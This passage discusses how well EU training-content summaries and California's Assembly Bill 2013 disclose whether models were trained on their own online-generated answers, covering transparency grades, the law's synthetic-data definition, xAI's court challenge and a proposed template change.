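The same group grades the summaries it can find on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but have none. Apertus 1.5 gets a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness despite its one-word entry. Synthetic data has little weight in the grades. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the paper behind the method, has 242 checks, of which 28 concern synthetic data and other sources combined. A good grade therefore doesn't mean that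 a reader can learn anything about an online run from the summary.

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning, so it probably covers preference training. Developers must also state whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development".

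It is doubtful that on-policy sampling counts as synthetic data generation. The law defines the term as using seed data to create "artificial data that have some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". In an online run, the obvious seed data are the prompts, which the answers don't usually resemble. A lawyer could argue that the seed data are the model's pretraining texts, whose characteristics its answers do share. On that reading, almost anything a language model writes for training would qualify.

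The law's other requirements, including disclosure of the number of data points and the types of labels, apply to "datasets". Developers may estimate the number of data points if a dataset is dynamic. A saved run log could well count as a dataset. It is less clear whether a stream of answers counts if the developer deletes each batch after use. If the law applies, the developer can comply by answering yes to the question about synthetic data and adding a rough count. Explaining the purpose of the synthetic data is optional.

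xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging the law in court. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, a federal judge refused to suspend it for the company, and xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that refusal.

The European Commission can revise its template as it gains experience. It could remove most of the doubt by adding two questions to section 2.5, asking whether the model trained on answers it wrote during training and who or what judged those answers. An auditor would still need the guidelines and the run log to find out where a value came from, and neither law requires a developer to keep them.
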